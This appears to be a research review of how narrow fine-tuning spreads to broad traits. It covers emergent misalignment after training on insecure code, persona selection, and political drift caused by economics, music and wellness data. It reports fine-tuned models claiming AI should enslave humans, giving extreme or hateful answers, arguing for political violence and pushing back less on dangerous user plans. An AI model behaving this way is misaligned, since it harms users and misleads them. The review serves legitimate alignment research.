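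The "prior" here stands for whatever makes one solution easier for the training algorithm to reach than another, since fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Finding out what that is requires experiments.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow fine-tuning having broad effects is a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, without labelling the code as insecure. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

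The 20% comes from a small selection of questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. The effect also varied by model. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers specifically asked for code, whereas El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley told the newspaper that more capable models generalise better, and that the misalignment is the dark side of this ability. If that is right, current models might also generalise more from gardening advice, though a comparison of a few OpenAI models is weak evidence of a trend.

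The result is relevant to implicit framing because most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course. In that context, the code no longer implied an author who would slip flaws into a stranger's program. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found no such drop, with misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

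Advice is closer to the running example than code is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of the domains made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

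That last result limits the analogy. The sensor and the straw mulch are both good advice, so neither set should make the copy harmful. Harm is also an unusually strong category in human writing, because countless stories, laws and arguments connect one kind of wrongdoing to another. Far less text connects an unfamiliar way of pruning with a new bus timetable. An earlier experiment from Betley's organisation, the nonprofit Truthful AI, did not involve harm. Quanta Magazine describes how the researchers trained models on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples never contained words like "risk", but the model later described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". So a model can extract a general trait from a consistent slant in its examples, though here the trait was almost visible in each example because every choice was openly a gamble.

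### Why training may reach the broad solution first

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. To train such a narrow model, Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They then compared it with a model trained without the penalty, which had become broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the finding as showing that training reaches the broad solution much more easily, as measured by efficiency (how well a solution fits the training data for the size of its change to the weights) and stability (how well that fit survives small disturbances of the weights).

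One possible reason is the cost of a condition. A narrow model has to apply the rule "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and the condition will sometimes fail. Suppose a broad model gives each bad training answer a probability of 0.90. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95 questions out of 100, but only 0.05 on the five that it doesn't recognise as medical. The training loss is the average of the negative logarithm of these probabilities:

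$$\text{broad: } -\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11 \qquad \text{narrow: } -(0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

The narrow model does better on 95 questions but has nearly twice the loss, because confident mistakes add so much to a logarithmic loss. Gardening also has borderline questions, such as whether composting kitchen scraps counts. These would shift the likelihood ratio from exactly 1 toward the broad rule.

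This explanation is an untested hypothesis and probably incomplete. Language models are very good at recognising a subject, and even a rule that covered every remotely medical question would not apply to whether AI should rule the world. The calculation does not explain why "bad advice" and "bad politics" are close enough inside the model for one rule to cover both.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution, one that would fit the training data equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and found no strong case of one. They tested only one dataset and varied only the schedule, so such a solution may still exist.

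The breadth of a lesson also seems to depend on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain and tested them in others, including cooking and home repairs. They compared the rate of the trait inside and outside the training domain and found roughly this relation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

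The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was close to 0 and the slope $\beta$ was close to 1, so a model that flattered users in 80% of its legal answers also flattered them in about 80% of its financial ones. Unsafe advice carried over only in part. Training only the last three layers of one Qwen model, rather than all of them, lowered the slope for unsafe advice by a median of 0.28, so the same examples can affect other topics more or less depending on which layers are trained.

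A liking for novelty might transfer like either trait. Partial transfer is the better guess, because a model must know what is usual in a subject to recommend something untried, whereas sycophancy requires little knowledge of the subject. All the test domains in the study were kinds of advice, so the relation gives little evidence about transfer from advice to public policy.

### Training as the selection of a persona

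The most developed explanation of these results treats training examples as evidence about a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, we can predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question, because training makes the assistant more like that character. Someone who plants flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious. The same reasoning applies to a model that answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century after training on archaic bird names.

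A gadget lover, a shop assistant or a horticulture student who has just read about soil might each recommend a moisture sensor in answer to the tomato question, and they would vote differently. The persona account therefore predicts that a shift is likely, but it can't predict the direction until someone establishes which character the answers suggest. Its prediction about context is more specific. Broad misalignment fails to appear when the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, since the model is then only doing what it was asked. By analogy, if every gardener in the novelty set had written "I've tried the usual things, so suggest something new", recommending the sensor would be weak evidence of the adviser's taste, and the effect on the model's answers about bus policy should shrink.

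Measurements inside models give the account some support. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Nadaf located the relevant directions before any harmful training. He had the model process identical text twice, with the speaker described first as reckless and then as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Removing those directions during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving bad advice in the training domain, so the procedure may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

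Nadaf also tested whether spreading the evidence over more domains makes the lesson generalize more broadly, as the calculation with home repairs implies. He kept the amount of bad data constant and divided it among four domains. The probability of misaligned answers in other domains rose by more than the separate effects of the four domains could explain, but the excess was only about a tenth of the total. A judge model rated 26.9% of the actual answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one domain, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

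### Rival explanations

Forgetting is a simpler explanation. Safety training comes late and might be shallow, so any further training could wear it away. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code causes misalignment by eroding earlier alignment. Two findings count against forgetting as the full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models, question by question, with the original model from before any assistant training. If forgetting had simply returned the models to that earlier state, their scores should have closely matched the original's, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

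Random disturbance is harder to dismiss, because fine-tuning shifts preferences even when the data favour none. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on data with no slant toward any animal, and the models' probabilities of naming particular animals as favourites still fluctuated irregularly. The probabilities fluctuated most for the animals a model had named most often at the start. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave moral questionnaires to four models, each playing a hundred characters. Training on insecure code reduced the repeatability of the answers by 75% on average, and training on good code by 60%. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale also rose, from 19% to 48% after good code and 73% after insecure code. A fine-tuned copy that only answers more extremely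 could therefore be mistaken for one with stronger views on bus policy.

A copy may also become more likely to voice opinions, as Terry suggested for the models trained on sports teams. Suppose the starting model answers 40 policy questions out of 100 and supports change in 20 of them, while the novelty copy answers 90 and supports change in 45. Support more than doubles as a share of all questions, but it is half of the answers given in both cases. To handle this, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals separately and, for behaviours such as sycophancy, leaves them out of the calculation.

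Comparing the novelty copy with the tradition copy helps to distinguish these accounts.

| Account | Novelty copy | Tradition copy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected persona | takes on opinions common among people who like new methods | takes on opinions common among people who like old ones |
| Forgetting | drifts toward the model from before assistant training | drifts the same way |
| Random disturbance | shifts differently each time the training is repeated | shifts differently each time |
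| Readiness to voice opinions | answers more questions with the same balance of views | does the same |

Only the persona account predicts a consistent difference between the copies, but surface features of the two sets could also create one. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of the effect vanished when the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers. More than one account may be true. Domingues and colleagues point out that each rests on a different combination of data, models and training set-ups, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

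### Whether attitudes to novelty hang together in people

If training selects a persona, the copy's politics will depend on which political views go with a liking for new methods among the people who wrote the model's training texts. Psychologists have studied this for decades, most influentially through Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, with values that serve compatible motives next to each other and conflicting values opposite. One side of the circle is openness to change, which includes self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement). The opposite side is conservation, made up of security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz places protecting nature, the other common meaning of "conservation", under a different value, universalism.

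The theory predicts a wider shift than the one this question is about. A copy that moved toward openness to change should give more weight to independence and excitement and less to safety and obedience, so it might oppose a town's first curfew for teenagers. A copy with a general preference for change would favour the curfew because it is new. If the novelty copy rejects new restrictions while welcoming new freedoms, it has probably acquired something like Schwartz's openness rather than a general stance toward change.

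Models seem to represent values roughly as Schwartz's circle arranges them. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models were right 68.3% of the time. When they were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value in 50.9% of cases, about twice as often as expected by chance, and an opposite value in only 6.4%. They mistook tradition for conformity far more often than the reverse. A model that confuses these values might learn about obedience from advice about straw mulch, although recognising a value in a text is a different task from learning one in training.

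The link from openness to politics is less settled. In *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition* (2003), John Jost and colleagues argued that conservative ideology has two core elements, resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, and that both help people manage uncertainty and threat. They pooled results from 88 samples in 12 countries and found an average correlation of −0.32 between conservatism and openness to experience, a personality trait that covers curiosity and a taste for variety. If models have learned this pattern, the novelty copy should move left on economic questions as well as cultural ones.

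Ariel Malka and colleagues (2014) tested how far the pattern extends, using surveys from 51 countries. They measured how much people valued conformity, security and tradition over self-direction and stimulation, which is close to Schwartz's opposition. People on the conservation side reliably held more right-wing views on cultural matters. On economic matters they were, on average, slightly to the left, perhaps because people who want security may well want the state to provide it. This leftward economic tendency was weaker among people who follow politics closely and in countries where opinions are more consistently grouped into left and right. It was stronger in Eastern Europe, where the older order was communist. Applied to a model, the finding suggests that a novelty copy would move left on cultural questions and either stay the same or move slightly right on economic ones.

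Four proposals, each new to the place concerned, distinguish the possibilities. The table shows the expected change in the novelty copy's support.

| New proposal | General stance toward change | Pattern in Jost and colleagues | Pattern in Malka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalise cannabis | rises | rises | rises |
| Require daily prayer in state schools | rises | falls | falls |
| Raise unemployment benefit | rises | rises | steady or falls slightly |
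| Introduce school vouchers | rises | falls | steady or rises slightly |

Support for the prayer requirement is the most useful result to look for, since neither survey pattern predicts it. Which pattern a model is more likely to have learned depends on its training text. A large share of that text is American, and people who write about politics online probably follow politics more closely than the average survey respondent, so it seems more likely that the model learned the pattern in which left–right views are more tightly linked.

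The correlations also suggest that any shift should be modest. With a correlation of 0.32, someone one standard deviation above average in openness has about a 63% chance of being on the liberal side of the median, compared with 50% for someone of average openness. The tomato answers are less direct evidence of politics, because they first have to indicate general openness. If that link is also 0.32, and gardening habits relate to politics only through openness, the two correlations multiply to about 0.10 and the chance falls to 54%. A model that applied these correlations accurately would barely shift. A larger shift would mean that the model exaggerates the association into a stereotype, which is quite possible given how extreme the fine-tuned models' questionnaire answers became in Costa and Vicente's experiments.

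### What happens when the prompt states the value

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) provide some direct evidence on whether models connect openness with politics. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, they told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values, which they briefly described. They then asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics, religion and personality, using 50 statements for each attitude. In the Qwen model for which they show the correlations, prompts for openness to change and for conservation produced opposed patterns of agreement across the whole range of attitudes. Prompts for conservation and for self-enhancement (power and achievement) led to more agreement with conservative political statements than prompts for openness and for concern for others did.

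The models also reproduced the circle. On a standard 40-item values questionnaire, the correlations between values in simulated populations closely resembled those in human studies, with an average similarity between 0.74 and 0.87 depending on the model. So these models have the association that a persona shift would depend on. The experiment doesn't show whether the association follows Jost's pattern or Malka's, because the political comparison uses a single conservatism score that doesn't separate economic from cultural views.

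The prompts named the value outright, unlike the gardening sets. In a variation, the researchers replaced the description with a values questionnaire completed by a value-prompted model, so the models had to infer the value from the answers. The similarity between the models' value-behaviour links and those of humans averaged 0.59 with the explicit description and 0.415 with the questionnaire alone, although some models used the implicit information better than others. Even the questionnaire contained direct questions about values. Two hundred recommendations about slugs and bread crusts provide much less evidence of a value, though fine-tuning on them could still have a stronger effect than a prompt.

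## Experiments in which narrow training moved policy stances in a predicted direction

Several research groups have trained a model on one subject and found that its answers on other subjects moved left or right politically, in the direction the training data leaned. The experiments differ mainly in how openly partisan the training answers were. The gardening sets take no political side, so the experiments with less partisan training data are more relevant to them.

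### Training on openly partisan answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 then answered each question from both the left and the right. For example, the right-leaning answer to a question about a border wall was that it is very beneficial. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, leaving out questions that touched on the other five topics. GPT-4 labelled the copies' answers on all six topics as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), so the average could shift by at most 2 points.

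Training on right-leaning answers moved GPT-3.5 an average of 1.18 points to the right on the five topics absent from training, and training on left-leaning answers moved it an average of 0.32 points to the left. The corresponding averages for Llama 2 were 0.54 and 0.42. GPT-3.5 had less room to move left, since it scored −0.85 on gender before training. A few shifts were in the opposite direction from the training. For example, Llama 2 moved 0.20 points to the left on crime and guns after training on right-leaning answers about immigration.

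The test prompt probably inflated these shifts, because it asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". A model under that instruction is pushed to pick a side, and training may change which side it picks without changing what it would say to an ordinary user. Chen and colleagues also worried that the copies had merely learned partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognises. They gave the copies the Political Compass Test as a check, and the scores moved in the expected directions. That helps a little, though rewording alone can move scores on that test a long way. (A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), links such shifts to neurons involved in politics in general.)

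*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that used matched pairs of model copies and multiple-choice questions, so tone could not affect the scores. Both copies in a pair received the same survey questions and candidate answers, but the simulated users who supplied the preferences were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. In the strictest version, the researchers removed a whole policy domain from training and tested the copies only on that domain.

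The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers on 39.8% of these questions. In all five repetitions, the answers of the copy trained on Democrats' feedback were on average relatively more popular with Democrats. The other models shifted less consistently. Mistral 7B's shifts were consistent mainly on economic and welfare questions, and the direction of GPT-OSS-20B's shifts varied with the domain and the prompt format. Some of the disagreement within pairs is probably noise, because Törnberg and colleagues did not measure how often two copies trained on the same feedback would disagree. But noise would not keep producing the same political direction. Stronger training also increased disagreement between the Qwen copies, from 3.1% of unseen questions across all domains after light training to 40.9% after the training used in the main experiment.

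Training on one topic may shift a model's answers on related topics more than on distant ones. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the spread of the American public's survey answers on one topic at a time. Its answers on other topics also moved closer to the public's in all but one pairing of topics, and training on politics had one of its largest effects on questions about trust in institutions. But part of this gain may come from changes in the model's confidence rather than its opinions. Rescaling the original model's confidence by a single factor, without any training, cut its average distance from the public from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning cut it to 0.13 on unseen questions. A model that had learned only how confident to be would therefore improve on every topic.

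Jo also asked for free-text answers on subjects such as the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no clear difference between the fine-tuned and original models, so a shift in multiple-choice answers doesn't always carry over to free text. The training had used only the letters of multiple-choice options.

### Two hundred economics answers

The study by Graham and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the closest to the gardening experiment so far. Its main datasets are the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions described earlier. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and tested it on ten subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question, the shift is

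$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{tuned}} - \bar{s}_{\text{start}}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{tuned}}$ is the fine-tuned copy's average score over repeated answers and $\bar{s}_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's. A subject's shift is the average over its questions, and a negative shift is a move to the right. The number of subjects whose average shift differs significantly from zero gives what the researchers call the breadth of generalisation.

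Across the ten subjects, the mean shift was −0.19 for the copy trained on the right-leaning set and +0.17 for the copy trained on the left-leaning set. The two copies were trained on the same questions but ended up 0.36 apart, over a third of the scale. Both shifted significantly on all ten subjects. The table shows five of the subjects.

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
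|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The shift extended to everyday matters such as holiday plans and food. Answers to 46 control questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The fine-tuned copies also scored within one percentage point of the original model on school mathematics problems, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

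The study trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 per dataset, so its confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, which can be large. This weakness is less serious than it would be with a single pair of copies, because pairs trained on quite different data also differed in their policy stances in the direction their training data was slanted.

The effect was smaller on Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, where the mean shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. More training and a larger adapter both increased the effect.

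### Music, finance and office advice

The music datasets are further from policy than the economics ones. In one pair, a country-music fan and someone who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop answer the same 100 questions. Neither set discusses policy, yet the shifts on the ten subjects were about as large as those from economics, averaging −0.22 for the country fan and +0.15 for the other. However, Graham and colleagues wrote the country fan as a conservative, working-class American. When a parent asks what to play for the children, the fan recommends Johnny Cash and lyrics that "aren't filthy". A reader could guess how the fan votes from a handful of answers, but couldn't do the same for someone who recommends straw mulch.

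Other datasets resemble those a company might actually use. One contains 62 practical questions about business and finance, on topics such as portfolio allocation and pricing, with right-leaning and left-leaning answers. Training produced a shift of −0.14 with the right-leaning answers and +0.13 with the left-leaning ones, roughly three-quarters of the size of the shifts in the main economics experiment. Training on 50 pieces of workplace advice focused on diversity and inclusion produced a shift of +0.15, about 90% of the shift from the left-leaning answers in the main economics experiment.

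The finance result is more surprising than the workplace result, because the workplace answers already touch on politics. They take positions on pronouns and on why women leave a company.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect with financial advice from Reddit. The advice leaned right, and fine-tuning on it moved a model to the right on unrelated political topics. They attribute this shift to the slant staying the same across examples while the financial lessons vary, with one covering pensions and another mortgages. Each example moves the weights in its own direction for the lesson and in a common direction for the slant, so the movement from the slant adds up over many examples and becomes the largest single component of the adapter. When the researchers trained the model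 again and blocked movement along that component, the political drift fell by more than half and the financial advice did not get worse.

The same reasoning applies to advice about tomatoes, slugs and bread crusts that recommends varied remedies but consistently favors untried ones. But it holds only if this slant differs enough from the starting model's usual advice, since otherwise training has little to change. The gardening sets may not meet this condition.

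### Training compared with prompting

Graham and colleagues also used the five-example prompts to measure how much of the shift they could get without training. The prompts told the original GPT-4.1 to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They define amplification as the fine-tuned copy's shift minus this prompted shift. Because the instruction encourages the prompted model to generalise, the comparison is a cautious one.

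Prompting reproduced most of the effect of training on new economics questions, but on the ten other subjects it did so only with left-leaning examples. Those examples moved the prompted model by an average of +0.15, about three-quarters of the shift from training. Right-leaning examples moved it by about −0.01, compared with −0.2 for training, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly to the left.

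One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 starts out a little left of centre. If so, five left-leaning examples match a tendency it already has on every subject, whereas five right-leaning ones may affect only its economic views. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the paper's suggestion that prompting is an inexpensive way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. A company that previewed the right-leaning set this way would have seen almost no effect outside economics and might have gone ahead. Similarly, if five pieces of novelty advice in a prompt failed to change a model's view of on-demand minibuses, training on two hundred might still change it.

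### Extreme answers

Some fine-tuned copies gave answers far outside their training data. The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [a group or topic]?", 20 times each. A judge found no extreme answers from the starting model or the copy trained on balanced economics. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the country-music copy 51%. These included claims that differences between racial groups are largely inherited, and hostile generalisations about minorities. The left-leaning economics copy almost never gave extreme answers to open questions, but it argued for political violence when a prompt asked it to.

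Results followed the predicted direction less closely on prompts that push toward extreme views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics copy scored 0.28 for extremity on far-right prompts and 0.31 on far-left prompts, up from 0.09 and 0.11 for the starting model. A rightward shift alone should not have raised the score on far-left prompts. The balanced copy's scores also rose, to 0.28 and 0.22. So fine-tuning here partly made the models more likely to go along with leading questions in either direction.

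### How much of the shift is tone

The academic style of the economics answers could account for some of the judged shift. To test this, Graham and colleagues rewrote the answers in the friendly tone of an ordinary chatbot, kept the content the same, and trained new copies on them. In written answers, the gap between the right-leaning and left-leaning copies shrank by about a quarter. The right-leaning copy's share of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%.

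The forced-choice results look different. In 159 questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, the model could answer only with a letter. The copy trained on right-leaning academic answers picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the copy trained on left-leaning ones picked it 84% of the time. For the conversational versions the figures were 27% and 83%, so the gap was less than a tenth smaller. Register apparently affected how the copies wrote much more than which side they chose. These results are the study's best evidence that training changed more than the copies' style.

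The numbers were smaller on an outside benchmark, OpinionsQA, which consists of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. The researchers measured how close each model's answers were to those of Democrats and subtracted how close they were to those of Republicans. The starting model scored +0.05, the right-leaning copy +0.01 and the left-leaning copy +0.07. These differences are small partly because a model's score can never exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and on many survey questions the parties are not far apart. On one set of questions about guns, where the parties are far apart, the left-leaning copy scored +0.21 and the right-leaning copy −0.03.

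### The rightward drift of balanced answers

Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by about 0.05 on average, with a significant shift on all ten subjects, though balanced answers should not have moved it at all. The balanced set moved Gemma-3 further to the right (−0.060) than the right-leaning set did (−0.039).

Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's original views. A simpler possible explanation is that a model trained on balanced answers learns to give both sides, so it scores close to 0.5 on everything. For a model that starts left of centre, that counts as moving right. The balanced copy of GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 on new economics questions, compared with 0.54 for the starting model, and Gemma-3 went from 0.58 to 0.52 on the other subjects.

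Register also seems to contribute, because the drift almost disappeared when the balanced answers were conversational. Fine-tuning can move political scores even when the data are neutral. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, half political and half neutral. The neutral datasets changed the models' scores about as often as the political ones.

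The comparison between the right-leaning and left-leaning copies still holds, but the individual shifts look different when measured from the balanced copy instead of the starting model. Measured that way, the left-leaning answers had the larger effect on GPT-4.1, and the right-leaning answers had no rightward effect on Gemma-3's written text. Gemma-3's forced choices do fall in the expected order. The right-leaning copy picked the left-leaning option 21% of the time, the balanced copy 32%, the starting model 39% and the left-leaning copy 46%.

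### Wellness language and literal right turns

In another, non-political part of the study, Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. One was scientific, one was pseudoscientific, and one was accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and wholesome food. The judge scored answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

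Training on the accurate wellness answers made the model much more credulous, raising its score by 0.49 on health and 0.45 on gardening. But it also raised the score by 0.27 on the control questions about hobbies, and training on the scientific answers lowered it there by the same amount. An opinion about a hobby like jigsaw puzzles can hardly be pseudoscientific, so the judge must have been responding at least partly to tone.

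Tone can't explain all of the results, though. The researchers wrote 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as cutting down their insulin. The starting model scored 0.74 for pushing back, while the copy trained on wellness answers scored 0.58, even though those answers were accurate.

The rewriting changed content as well as tone. The scientific answer on bacterial growth explains the kinetics, while the wellness version replaces most of that explanation with household habits and personal assurances. Perhaps the model picked up the attitude of someone who finds such assurances sufficient. The wording of the sets could cause a similar problem in the gardening experiment. If the novelty answers were breezy and the tradition answers careful, the copies could come to differ in caution, and that difference would then show up in their views on untested policies.

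Oddly, the training also affected choices between physical directions. When asked questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the starting model chose right over left 44.5% of the time. This rose to 49% after training on right-leaning academic answers and fell to 36% after training on left-leaning ones. Preferences between clockwise and counterclockwise shifted in the same way, but preferences between east and west did not change.

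Graham and colleagues think this effect may be shallow, and it probably is. But it means that training can strengthen an association with a word as well as with a set of opinions. A test of the novelty copy should therefore include some questions where "new" is only part of a name, such as New Zealand. If the copy recommends holidays in New Zealand more often after training, some of its increased support for new bus routes may also come from the word.

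### Mixing in ordinary data

Companies rarely fine-tune on slanted data alone, so Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on equal parts economics answers and general help with programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still differed from the starting model on all ten subjects. The right-leaning copy lost nearly all of its shift; its mean shift was −0.02, and the effects were significant only on the environment and science.

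The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's initial lean, since a slant that opposes that lean should fade sooner when the training data is diluted. The added answers also sound like an ordinary chatbot, so they may have weakened the academic register as well as the ideology.

Openly partisan data had an effect even when far more diluted. When Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender into 52,000 general examples, Llama 2 still shifted substantially on other topics. Their model was older and smaller, and their test prompt asked for a political position, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, a fainter slant probably takes less dilution to cancel. The slant in gardening advice is fainter than in either study, and a few hundred such answers in a large mixed dataset might have no detectable effect.

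### From left and right to old and new

These experiments measured political position, not stance toward change. In the economics data, the right-leaning answers recommend a shift toward consumption taxes and the left-leaning answers recommend heavier taxes on wealth. Both would be large reforms in the United States, so the two sets differ in which changes they recommend but hardly at all in whether they recommend change. In the regression set out earlier, the gap between the two copies is a difference in $b_2$, the coefficient for political lean, and gives no information about $b_1$, the coefficient for change.

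In the workplace data, the progressive answers favor keeping existing arrangements. For example, when a manager asks about requiring everyone to return to the office five days a week, the progressive answer urges caution and defends the existing flexibility. A model trained on many answers like that could move left while becoming less favorable to change.

The economics answers also take sides on policy, so a model only has to extend a view from tax to prisons, whereas advice about tomatoes states no view that could extend to buses. The effect may also weaken as the test questions become less similar to the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes this pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations, though the shifts still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Models trained instead on documents presenting facts about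 subjects such as factory farming changed in sentiment on closely related questions, but their behaviour on other tasks did not change. Recommending a remedy is neither stating a belief nor reporting a fact, so it is hard to say which pattern gardening advice would follow.

One pair of datasets comes closer to a contrast between old and new. Graham and colleagues wrote two sets of answers to 150 questions about musical taste. The first set contains defenses of the classical canon and of the view that good taste takes training. The second contains arguments for openness to all kinds of music, with reminders that the guardians of taste have often been wrong, first about jazz, then rock, then hip-hop. The answers express respect for what is established in the first set and distrust of it in the second, and neither set touches on policy.

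The classical copy of GPT-4.1 barely moved on average (−0.03), because rightward shifts on personal relationships offset leftward shifts on the environment and on politics outside the West. The popular-music copy moved left by about 0.16. On forced-choice questions, Gemma-3's classical copy picked the left-leaning option 26% of the time and its popular-music copy 44%. So a contrast in attitudes to an artistic tradition can separate two copies politically. However, the training sets also differ in snobbery and in respect for experts, either of which could have caused the separation. A sports-team study by Terry also shows that a contrast in cultural identity does not always produce the expected separation.

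In presenting the work, Graham and colleagues say that they don't yet know the mechanism and that they would like to try dimensions other than left and right. The classical and popular sets would be a quick place to start, since training all sixteen of the study's Gemma-3 adapters took about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor. Retraining the adapters for these two sets and testing them on the four bus questions could show whether the popular-music adapter's answers favour free buses because they are progressive or because they are new.

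## Experiments in which the predicted shift did not appear

Narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's political answers, but not in the direction predicted from the training data. These failed predictions are relevant to the gardening sets because much of the training data in those experiments, like advice about tomatoes, contained no position on policy.

### Sports teams from the coasts and the South

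Terry expected a model trained to favour teams from coastal states to become more liberal, and a model trained to favour Southern teams to become more conservative. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 98 coastal examples and another copy on 99 Southern ones. In every example, the question was "What's your favorite sports team?" and the answer was only a name, such as "Clemson football".

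Terry then asked both copies nine questions fixed before the experiment, on subjects such as gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, welfare spending and the two main parties. Each answer was a single digit from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely replies. The starting model put over 95% of the probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. The copies spread their probability over several digits, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points.

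The two copies moved in similar ways. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the starting model almost always gave 9. Both also often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the starting model gave 5. A conservative persona might give the first rating and a liberal persona the second, but neither would likely give both. Graham and colleagues accurately cite the study as showing that sports preferences shift political beliefs, but the shift was not the predicted one.

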